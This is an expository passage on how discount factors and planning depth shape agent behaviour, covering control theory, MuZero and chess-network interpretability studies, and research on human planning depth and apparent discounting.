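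Breadth is a separate limit. In sparse sampling, a planner with a large H and a small C looks far ahead but may misjudge each action because it has tried it only a few times. Some planners have no fixed depth. The optimistic planning method that Granzotto, Postoyan and Daafouz (2019) discuss uses its computing budget to explore the most promising branches, so the depth it reaches depends on the budget and the agent's current state.

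A long plan based on a wrong model may also be worse than a short one. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, point out that model predictive control relies on forecasts from an approximate model. They study a different kind of "look-ahead", in which agents learn in advance exactly which states their next few actions would lead to, including the results of chance. A navigation app with live traffic reports gives drivers something similar. Better information about the future can make the best plan harder to compute. Using one step of this information optimally is computationally manageable, but with two or more steps the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP.

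An agent that is unsure of its present state may also have to give up reward now for information that helps it only later. If its planning horizon ends before the benefit arrives, it has no reason to gather that information. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, add a reward for reducing uncertainty, which gives the agent an immediate reason to gather information. On one grid task, their agent succeeded 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for the planner they tested it against.

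### Choosing γ and k together for stable control

Control engineers often care more about stability than about the highest return. A stable system settles at its target and stays near it. Engineers usually work with costs instead of rewards, and both kinds of short-sightedness can prevent a system from settling. With a low γ, staying off target forever may have a lower discounted cost than making a correction now. With a low k, the controller may count the cost of the correction but not the later costs it avoids.

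*Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions under which a high enough γ guarantees stability for controllers with unlimited lookahead. *Finite-Horizon Discounted Optimal Control* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to controllers that discount future costs and also have limited lookahead.

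Granzotto's thesis gives an explicit condition. In its simplest form, each step costs at least as much as the system's distance from the target, and the best possible total cost is never more than a times the initial distance. The system is then stable for all sufficiently high γ and k, and a pair is high enough if

(1 − γ) + a(1 − 1/a)ᵏ < 1/a

The first term is larger when the controller discounts the future more heavily, and the second is larger when it plans fewer steps ahead. Their sum must stay below a limit that depends on how hard the system is to bring under control.

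For example, Granzotto considers a motor that balances a pendulum upright, with a = 7. The condition gives these minimum depths:

| γ | Smallest k that meets the condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 0.95 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 34 |
| 0.87 | 41 |
| 0.86 | 51 |
| 6/7 (about 0.857) or less | None |

A less patient controller needs to plan further ahead to keep a pendulum upright, whereas in sparse sampling a less patient planner can stop sooner. The results differ because they use different standards of success. Sparse sampling aims for a nearly optimal discounted return, and a low γ makes distant mistakes count for less. The pendulum has to stay upright whatever γ the controller uses, and a low γ leaves less margin for the error that a short horizon introduces.

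These conditions guarantee stability, but a system that doesn't meet them may still be stable. In another of Granzotto's examples, an earlier analysis required a horizon of 196 steps, which the new analysis reduced to 71 without any change to the controller.

More patience and depth can also make an approximate controller worse. Granzotto simulated the pendulum with 1,000 pairs of γ and k, using a controller that approximated values on a 33 × 33 grid of states. The pendulum settled near its target only when both γ and k were large enough. On a slightly coarser 31 × 31 grid, it also failed to settle when γ was too close to 1 and k was too large, because the approximation errors were too large.

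Better leaf values can reduce the depth a controller needs far more than a sharper analysis can. The system that needed 196 steps under the earlier analysis needed only three under the same analysis once the planner added a suitable cost for the final state of its plan.

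## How each can substitute for the other in learning agents

An agent can learn good leaf values from experience. These values reflect rewards far beyond the reach of its search, so learning can substitute for lookahead. A low discount factor γ can also substitute for a limit on lookahead. An agent that cares about the distant future may do better if it plans with a low γ, because it doesn't yet know its world well enough to plan far ahead.

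### Values that store the future

The patient agent on the hill, with γ = 0.99, took the cash when k was 2 and its leaf value was zero. Suppose it now has only k = 1 but its leaf values are correct. It can trace the climb as far as the middle ledge, which is worth 9.8 because the summit is two steps further on. Its score for climbing is

0 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 9.8 = 9.6

This is the score that a planner with k = 10 would calculate, so the agent climbs. The leaf value doesn't have to be very accurate, because any estimate above about 1.02 for the middle ledge beats the cash.

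The agent can learn these values by climbing, through temporal-difference learning. After each step, it moves its estimate for the state it just left toward the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the next state. If all the estimates start at zero and each update completely replaces the old estimate, the first climb changes only the summit's value, to 10. The second climb raises the highest ledge to 9.9, and the third raises the middle ledge to 9.8. From then on, the planner with k = 1 chooses to climb.

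An agent that always takes the cash never learns what the ledges are worth, so something else, such as random exploration or a deeper search during training, has to get it up the hill those first three times.

Learned values also depend on the discount factor used to learn them. If the agent learns with γ = 0.5, the middle ledge is worth 2.5, so the climb scores 0.5² × 2.5 = 0.625 and the agent takes the cash. But if a planner with γ = 0.5 uses leaf values that another agent learned with γ = 0.99, the climb scores 0.5² × 9.8 = 2.45 and the planner climbs. Anyone who checked only the planner's γ would underestimate this agent's patience.

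### How much search still matters

AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, combines learned values with Monte Carlo tree search. Its successor MuZero also learns the model it searches with. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, MuZero's searches produce better training targets, and training on them improves later searches.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed parts of MuZero's search and retrained it on eight tasks to find out which uses of search matter most. The tasks included Atari games, simulated robots, a small version of Go, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In the scores below, 0 is the score of a randomly initialized policy and 100 is that of the full system.

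| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| For both, and also when tested | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. An agent trained with search but tested without it kept about 90 percent of the full system's score. Search during the test made a large difference in only two of the tasks, Go and Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm.

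Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth of the search tree during training to one, two, three or five actions, and the limit made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, trees two actions deep gave reasonable results, although deeper ones were better. A tree two actions deep has k = 1, like the planner on the hill. Shallow search can be enough because each round of training starts from values that already include the results of earlier rounds. In principle, ten rounds of two-step planning can carry information about a reward back twenty steps.

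Learned values are less reliable in states the agent seldom visits. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that tried every action equally, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. MuZero's usual search concentrates on actions to which its learned policy assigns high probability. The new search also reached states the agent would normally avoid, where the value estimates were often wrong and sometimes too high.

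Stored values can also go out of date. If someone removes the reward from the summit, a planner with k = 4 and an up-to-date model takes the cash immediately, while the agent with k = 1 keeps climbing until it has relearned the values. Hamrick and colleagues tested something similar by moving trained agents to unfamiliar mazes. Searching with a perfect simulator helped somewhat, but the agents still scored much lower than they would have after training in the new mazes.

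### Grandmaster chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how far learned values could replace search in chess. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single computer about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the estimates. During play, the network rates each legal move and the program picks the highest-rated one, without exploring the sequences of moves that could follow.

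The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

The table compares it with other programs. The two value networks try each legal move and rate the resulting position, but search no further.

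| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's value network | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

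Adding search to the same network still raised its rating by 440 to 480 points. A player with a lead that large should score more than 90 percent against its opponent. Learned values replaced enough search for the transformer to play very strongly, but it did not fully match the engine it learned from.

The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It sorted its predictions into 128 value ranges, and in an overwhelming position several moves could fall into the highest range. In one game it passed over a checkmate in three moves for a checkmate in five. Because it kept no record of its plans, it could switch between winning plans until it made a mistake or the game was drawn. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99 percent.

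The undiscounted planner that kept postponing its prize had a similar problem. Its values were chances of winning, which are the same whether the win comes early or late, so they gave it no reason to finish quickly. A discount factor slightly below 1 would make earlier wins worth more, though the network's value ranges would also need to be narrow enough to separate earlier wins from later ones.

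### Lookahead inside a network

A program without a search procedure can still look ahead if its network has learned to do so internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in the network that Leela Chess Zero uses to suggest moves. They ran it without the engine's tree search, so it chose each move in a single pass through 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not, since those were the most likely to need lookahead.

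The network keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that affected the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced its activity for one square with the activity from the altered board. If the square held information that mattered, the network would become less likely to choose the right move.

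The square where the player's second move would land (the third half-move, after the opponent's reply) was unusually important. Replacing the activity for that square in a middle layer had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. The most important of the unrelated squares had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent.

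Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the landing square of the third half-move back to that of the first. Setting this connection to zero changed one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, but in more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the third half-move from the network's internal activity. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for an untrained copy of the network.

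These experiments show that the network uses information about future moves, at least in difficult tactical positions. They don't reveal its full procedure, and they follow only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network also considers alternatives. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose another line. The paper also found traces of the fifth and seventh half-moves, though the seventh was hard to detect and seemed close to the network's limit.

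Even when the network finds the right move, it may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had chosen the right move but the final output was different. The network still showed signs of lookahead on these puzzles, but its last layers favored safer moves, and most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice. When they steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

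In 97 percent of the puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. It had looked far enough ahead and valued the result, so neither a low k nor a low γ explains these mistakes.

### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. Planning helps in Sokoban because a misplaced box can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

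Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict two things from the agent's internal activity for each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when displayed on the board. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that wouldn't work. When the agent was made to wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate because the agent used the extra time to improve its plan.

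To test whether these plans controlled behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the agent's internal activity so that it represented the long route as its plan. When the agent was choosing where to walk, it followed the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on which of its three layers they altered. Random changes of similar size succeeded about 30 percent of the time. When the agent was choosing where to push a box, the success rate was 56 to 81 percent, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random changes.

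An agent's design is therefore a poor guide to its lookahead depth, because the depth of its explicit search is only a minimum. A chess program that plays its network's first choice has no explicit lookahead, but the network may examine lines up to seven half-moves long. The Sokoban agent has no explicit planner whose k a designer could set, yet it plans further when it has more time. Farsighted behavior doesn't prove that an agent looks far ahead either, since the agent on the hill climbs even with k = 1 if its values are right.

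### Mixing lookahead and learned values

A planner can bring in learned values gradually instead of switching to them at a fixed step k. Hamrick and colleagues describe MuZero as one of a family of methods that alternate between planning and updating a policy. Each update may use one or several steps of planning. For the multi-step kind, they cite work by Yonathan Efroni and colleagues on "multiple-step greedy policies".

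A number κ (kappa) between 0 and 1 can set the amount of lookahead in each round. Imagine that after every step of its plan, the planner continues with probability κ and otherwise stops and uses the learned value V of the state it has reached. Its expected score for a course of action is

Σ (γκ)ᵗ × [rₜ + γ(1 − κ)V(sₜ₊₁)]

where the sum runs over all steps t from 0 onward and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows step t. With κ = 0, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, which is one-step planning. With κ = 1, it ignores the learned values and plans over the entire future.

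If every learned value on the hill is zero, the climb scores 9.6 × κ⁴, so the patient agent climbs only if κ is above about 0.57. If the learned values are correct, the climb scores 9.6 for any κ, so the amount of lookahead matters only when the values are wrong, as with k.

Inside the formula, κ acts as an extra discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, the planner discounts rewards by 0.891 per step, so its mean horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9. The learned values make up for the missing weight, so the agent as a whole is still patient. More lookahead also corrects the values faster. If they are wrong by at most e, the new scores are wrong by at most

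e × γ(1 − κ)/(1 − γκ)

When γ = 0.99, each round removes at least 1 percent of the largest possible error if κ = 0, and at least 9 percent if κ = 0.9. A designer can therefore choose between many easy rounds of planning and fewer hard ones.

### Planning with a lower discount factor

An agent may also do better by planning with a lower γ and adding nothing to replace the lost weight on later rewards. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation γ, which defines how well the agent has done, from the planning γ, which the agent uses to choose a policy. Lowering the planning γ can save computation, but it can improve the agent's choices only when the agent's model is imperfect, such as one estimated from limited data.

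One reason is that errors build up along a plan. If each predicted step has a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a four-step prediction is right 66 percent of the time and a twenty-step prediction 12 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues give a second, statistical reason. When γ = 0, the best policy is to take the highest immediate reward in every state, regardless of what follows. As γ rises, more policies could be the best one, depending on how the world works. An agent with little data and many candidate policies may pick one that fits the noise in its data, much as a complicated curve can.

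They proved a limit on the resulting loss. Let γₑ be the evaluation discount factor, γ the planning one, R the highest possible reward, and n the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

R × [1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning γ. The first term is the loss from planning with a γ below γₑ, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. This loss grows quickly as γ rises and shrinks as the agent gathers data.

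The planning γ that gives the lowest limit usually lies in between. If we treat Π as fixed, since it appears only inside a logarithm, the best mean horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows with the square root of n, so four times as much data justifies planning about twice as far ahead.

The formula is very conservative. With ten states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies as candidates, it gives a planning γ of 0.9 only after about 11,000 samples of each action in each state. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured the effect directly. They generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, and set the evaluation γ to 0.99. For each world, they produced 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 ten-step runs. The best planning γ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65.

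Limiting the planning depth k had the same effect in another experiment, where the planner had a correct simulator but could run only a limited number of simulated futures before each action. An intermediate depth gave the highest reward. Shorter plans helped because the planner had too few samples to judge longer ones, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then to 100,000.

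Such an agent plans with a low γ but isn't impatient, because its standard of success still gives distant rewards nearly full weight. It should raise its planning γ as its model improves, whereas more data would give a truly impatient agent no reason to become more patient. *POMRL* extends the result to an agent that faces a series of related tasks. What the agent learns from earlier tasks improves its model of the next one, so it can plan further ahead even with little data from that task. *POMRL* also notes that researchers commonly score Atari agents without discounting but train them with γ below 1.

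A low planning γ can hurt an agent whose model is good. On the hill, a patient agent that plans with γ = 0.5 takes the reward of 1 and gives up a climb that it values at 9.6. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the planning γ by cross-validation. For each candidate γ, the agent finds a policy using part of its data and tests it on a model built from the rest, then keeps the γ that does best. In their random worlds, this method did nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data.

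### When the agent can't see its full state

Limited observation can also favor a lower planning γ. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random worlds with ten states and then made groups of states look identical to the agent, which acted only on its latest observation. As the number of distinct observations fell, so did the Blackwell threshold, in general, which is the γ above which further increases don't change the best policy. When all ten states looked the same, an agent with γ = 0 had the best policy, because it couldn't plan to reach a state where it would act differently.

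A similar pattern appeared when agents learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the highest discount factor tested, 0.98, worked best. With moderate sensor noise, some lower discount factors did better. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task at any discount factor.

The random-world result depends on the agent having no memory. An agent that can remember what it sees may instead need a longer horizon when its observations are poor, so that it counts the later benefit of gathering information.

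The best γ may even vary from one situation to another. *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) considers worlds where some events are outside the agent's control, such as a hospital that allocates beds while a pandemic determines how many patients arrive. The case for a low planning γ gets stronger as the agent's model of these events gets worse. If the hospital can predict arrivals well in some conditions and badly in others, it may do best to plan further ahead when its predictions are good.

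### A different effective horizon

Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan use "effective horizon" in a different sense in a 2023 paper on the gap between reinforcement-learning theory and practice. Lefebvre and Durand describe this horizon as the smallest number of steps an agent must look ahead to find the optimal policy with high probability. It measures how much lookahead a task requires, whereas horizons based on discount weight measure how far ahead an agent cares about outcomes.

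A task can demand a lot of patience and little lookahead, or the reverse. An agent needs a mean horizon of more than 200 steps to wait one step for a reward of 1 instead of taking 0.995 immediately, but it has to look only one step ahead. On the hill, an agent prefers the climb whenever γ is above about 0.56, a mean horizon of 2.3 steps, but with a leaf value of zero it has to look four steps ahead to find the summit. Learned values can reduce the lookahead a task requires, but not the patience. With correct values for the ledges, the agent on the hill needs no more than one step of lookahead, but it still has to be patient enough to climb for the reward of 10.

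## How to tell impatience from short foresight in behaviour

Three of the four agents at the foot of the hill take the cash, and that choice alone doesn't show why. An experimenter can find out by changing the hill. Suppose the reward at the summit rises from 10 to 100. The impatient deep planner (γ = 0.5, k = 10) now values the climb at 100 × 0.5⁴ = 6.25, so it climbs. The patient shallow planner (γ = 0.99, k = 2) still takes the cash because the summit is beyond its search.

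The experimenter can also delay both rewards. Suppose the agent must choose now, but the cash arrives in five steps and the summit's reward of 10 in nine. The impatient deep planner still prefers the cash, which it values at 0.031, against 0.020 for the climb. The shallow planner finds neither reward within two steps, so it scores both options at 0 and has no preference. A hyperbolic discounter may reverse its choice. For example, with weights of 1/(1 + 3t), it takes the cash if it is available now, but prefers the climb if both rewards are five steps further away.

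In another kind of test, the experimenter keeps the rewards the same but improves what the agent knows, either by giving it time to search four steps ahead or by telling it what is at the summit. Of these two agents, only the patient shallow planner then switches to climbing.

| Agent | Original hill | Prize of 100 | Both options five steps later | Outcome revealed | Prize of 100, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
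| γ = 0.99, k = 10 | Climb | Climb | Climb | Climb | Climb |
| γ = 0.99, k = 2 | Cash | Cash | No preference | Climb | Climb |
| γ = 0.5, k = 10 | Cash | Climb | Cash | Cash | Climb |
| γ = 0.5, k = 2 | Cash | Cash | No preference | Cash | Climb |

Each agent has its own pattern of answers. The agent that is both impatient and shallow climbs only if the experimenter raises the prize and reveals it.

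Varying the prize more finely gives an estimate of γ. The impatient deep planner switches to climbing when the summit is worth more than 16, or 1/0.5⁴. If the summit were two steps away instead of four, this planner would switch at 4. The patient shallow planner would switch at about 1.02 if the summit were two steps away, but no prize would be large enough to make it switch if the summit were three steps away.

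### What the tests assume

Raising the prize works as a test only if the agent values 100 about ten times as much as 10. An agent with little use for more might value the larger prize at 15. With γ = 0.5, it would then score the climb at 0.94 and keep taking the cash, like a shallow planner. A larger prize might also make a shallow planner search harder, find the summit, and so look impatient. An agent that relies on learned leaf values can respond to the new prize with very little lookahead once it has relearned them.

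The delay test works only if the choice is binding, because an agent that could choose again later would reveal only its later preference. The agent must also have to search for the rewards. Experiments on human patience usually describe both rewards, so participants don't have to search.

Extra thinking time helps only if the agent uses it to look far enough ahead to see the summit. Telling the agent the outcome works only if the agent believes it. The test can also go wrong if γ stands for a risk of stopping, because an agent with full foresight could then change its choice on learning that the climb is safe.

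An experimenter can also vary how hard a reward is to find without changing how far away it is. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the orange star is harder to find, the agent goes to the blue one instead, even though the best route to the orange star hasn't become any longer. Discounting depends on the length of the route, so it can't explain the change.

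### Patient agents with noisy forecasts

Someone told about a payment of $110 in 31 days doesn't have to search for it, but still has to judge how much it will be worth when it arrives. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) models agents that are perfectly patient but make errors in these judgments, which tend to be larger for more distant rewards.

Let u be the true value of a reward t steps away. The agent knows from experience that rewards of this kind have an average value μ and a variance V. It then imagines the reward and gets a noisy signal of its value:

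s = u + error

The error is zero on average and has variance Wt, so the agent judges an immediate reward perfectly and a distant one poorly. If the rewards and the errors both follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule tells the agent to take a weighted average of the signal and the usual value:

estimate = D(t) × s + (1 − D(t)) × μ

The weight on the signal is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between rewards:

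D(t) = V/(V + Wt) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = W/V

Errors cancel out over many such judgments, so the average estimate is μ + D(t)(u − μ). If μ is zero, this is D(t) × u. The agent then values the reward, on average, as a hyperbolic discounter would, although it doesn't prefer earlier rewards to later ones. Gabaix and Laibson argue that μ will often be close to zero because good and bad events are both common, and even a pleasant event takes time the agent could have spent on something else.

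When μ is not zero, the estimates can differ from the true values in ways that discounting can't produce. Suppose μ = 1 and α = 0.1. At a distance of ten steps, an event worth 3 seems to be worth 2 on average, and an event worth 0.5 seems to be worth 0.75. An event worth −1 seems neutral at ten steps and pleasant beyond that. Discounting with a positive weight can't make a loss seem like a gain, though it can make the loss seem smaller.

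### The pothole

Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the model with a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Steering around it now would cost 2, and hitting it would cost 4. Most potholes are small, so the driver's prior has a mean loss of 1 and a variance of 1. The pothole is hard to see from so far away, and the error in the driver's signal has a variance of 9. The weight on the signal is therefore 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the average estimate of the loss is

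1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3

This is less than 2, so the typical driver keeps going and hits the pothole. The driver would steer away only if the signal suggested a loss of more than 11, which happens about 1 percent of the time.

The driver gives a loss a few seconds away the same full weight as an immediate one, but underestimates the size of the pothole. An observer who knew the true size might therefore think the driver cared less than half as much about the later loss. A warning sign showing the true size would change this driver's decision, but an impatient driver who already saw the pothole clearly would ignore it.

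### The confused social scientist

The model also produces the preference reversals that economists associate with hyperbolic discounting. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1.5 one step later, with μ = 0 and V = W = 1, about 69 percent of these patient agents take the 1 if it is available now. If they have to choose five steps in advance, only about 46 percent choose the 1.

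Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who studies such choices. The scientist knows the true value of every reward and sees how often agents choose the earlier one, but assumes that the agents also know these values, discount them and choose with random error. Fitting a standard statistical model with normally distributed errors then gives a discount function of exactly D(t), or D(t)/D(0) if even immediate rewards are uncertain. The fitted model predicts every choice probability correctly, so more choices of the same kind would never show that the scientist's assumption is wrong. Researchers who fit discount curves to language models' answers may be making the same mistake.

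### Learning and commitment

Learning can distinguish poor forecasting from a time preference. Practice, time to think and better information should reduce forecasting errors, and therefore the apparent discounting they cause, but should not change a true time preference. The model also predicts that agents will be patient in areas they know well and impatient in unfamiliar ones.

Gabaix and Laibson cite several studies that fit these predictions. Monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same delays. People given an extra hour to decide how to divide work between now and later chose more patiently. Teaching older workers how delaying retirement raises their Social Security payments reduced early retirement by four percentage points over the following year.

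None of these results proves that the subjects were fully patient. Even an impatient worker might retire later after learning that the payments are larger than expected. People with higher IQ scores tend to discount less, as the model predicts, but this might be because they have different preferences. The result from the extra hour is better evidence, because the hour gave people more time to think without telling them anything new.

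In the model, agents are also more patient when the stakes are high, because they have more reason to forecast carefully. This makes the prize test harder to interpret in people, since a larger prize may improve their forecasts as well as outweigh their discounting.

Another difference is that a hyperbolic discounter who knows it will abandon its plan may pay to remove the temptation. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a 50-year-old who deletes a chess app to stop playing it. The agents in their own model never want to restrict their choices. They change their minds because they get better information as the rewards approach, and a commitment would stop them from using it. If people behave like these agents, that could explain why markets offer few products whose main purpose is commitment, and why people in experiments are rarely willing to pay much for it.

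Not wanting commitment is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, though. A geometric discounter doesn't want commitment either, because it keeps to its plans, and neither does a hyperbolic discounter that hasn't yet noticed its own reversals. The test is more useful after an agent has had time to learn about itself, because a hyperbolic discounter should then start to want commitment, while a poor forecaster should become more patient.

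Researchers also have to rule out distrust, because people may choose the earlier payment if they doubt that the later one will arrive. Gabaix and Laibson suggest asking people how likely they think the later payment is to arrive. Experience can reduce or increase distrust, depending on whether promised payments arrive, whereas in Gabaix and Laibson's model experience makes forecasts more accurate.

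### Noise that grows and limits that don't

The apparent discount function depends on how the forecasting noise grows with delay. If the noise at delay t has variance n(t), the weight on the signal is V/(V + n(t)).

| Variance of the noise | Apparent discounting |
|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to the delay | Hyperbolic: 1/(1 + αt) |
| Equals V(1/δᵗ − 1), so it grows exponentially | Geometric: δᵗ |
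| Zero now, then the same at every later step | One drop after the present, then constant |
| Zero up to step k, then unlimited | Full weight up to step k, then none |

Gabaix and Laibson derive the first three cases and call the assumptions needed for geometric discounting "heroic". The last case is a planner with γ = 1, a lookahead depth of k and a leaf value equal to the prior mean, so a hard limit on lookahead is an extreme form of noisy forecasting.

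Less extreme noise can make the prize test give the wrong result. Suppose a patient agent at the foot of the hill makes forecasts with α = 3. On average it estimates the summit's reward of 10 at 10/13 = 0.77, so it usually takes the cash. If the reward rises to 100, its average estimate rises to 7.7, and it usually climbs. The prize test would therefore classify this patient agent as impatient. Unlike a reward beyond a hard limit, a reward that the agent forecasts with noise can change its choice if the reward is large enough.

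A second version of the model comes closer to a lookahead limit. Future events have N components, and the agent imagines each component one step at a time, so imagining n components t steps ahead takes n × t units of effort. With ten components and 20 units of effort, an agent can imagine all ten up to two steps ahead, five at four steps and two at ten. The weight on a reward is the fraction of components the agent has imagined, so for this agent it stays at 1 for two steps and then falls as 2/t.

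### Measuring how far people plan

Researchers who study planning depth often use short games and puzzles, where impatience is unlikely to matter much. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board, trying to get four in a row. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so players can't memorize them all.

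The researchers fitted a planning model to each player's moves. The model scores positions by counting patterns such as three pieces in a row, explores the most promising continuations first and sometimes misses a pattern. They measured planning depth as the length of the line of play the model rated best for both sides. In one experiment with 40 players, the model predicted about 41 percent of moves. The squares it searched also partly matched where players looked, although it was fitted only to their moves.

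In another experiment, 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their planning depth increased by about a quarter of a step per session. Their ratings rose by 90 points on the scale that chess players use. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so they didn't plan deeper by thinking for longer. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

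To test their measure, the researchers gave 30 players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Players planned further ahead when they had more time, which is the assumption behind the thinking-time test. But they didn't play any better, possibly because they also overlooked more patterns. An experimenter who looked only at the game results would have concluded that the extra time made no difference.

The model fitted players best with planning depths of 4 to 6, which is deeper than players report or earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that the later moves in these plans are only loosely worked out. The model also often keeps searching after it has settled on a move, which can add depth without changing the choice.

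People seem to look far fewer moves ahead in games they have never played. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play 1,808 matches of unfamiliar board games, plus tic-tac-toe, and nobody played the same game twice. A model that looked one step ahead predicted their moves better than one that looked about five steps ahead, and it best explained play in 37 of 41 games. The deeper model also scored positions more expertly, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. Towards the end of games, when there were fewer moves to consider, versions of the one-step model that looked further ahead did about as well as the original.

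A well-designed puzzle can reduce the need for a fitted model. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people traced a path through a grid to collect gems without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, which require a plan that covers up to eight gems. Planning depth depends on the person and the task. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* (2023) found that older adults planned about 0.3 fewer steps ahead than younger ones, and that both groups planned further ahead when they had more actions to take.

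### When people stop thinking about a plan

A model of limited planning can be mathematically the same as discounting. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, showed 46 volunteers six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed amount of money. After learning the map, the volunteers planned sequences of two to eight moves. Most moves won 20 or 140 pence or lost 20, but a few carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group.

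A model that always planned to the end of the sequence predicted 77 percent of the choices. Huys and colleagues then added a constant chance, at each step, that the person would stop thinking ahead and treat everything beyond that step as zero. This is equivalent to geometric discounting, with γ equal to the probability of continuing at each step. A constant risk that the world itself stops is equivalent to geometric discounting in the same way.

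The researchers found that people were more likely to stop thinking about a sequence right after a large loss, and so missed the gains that followed. Suppose a person continues past an ordinary move with probability 0.8 but past a large loss with probability 0.4. Losing 70 and then winning 140 gains 70 overall, but the person scores it as −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14. Losing 20 and then winning 20 gains nothing, but scores −20 + 0.8 × 20 = −4, so the person prefers it. No discount factor could produce this pattern, because the two wins come after the same delay and would get the same weight.

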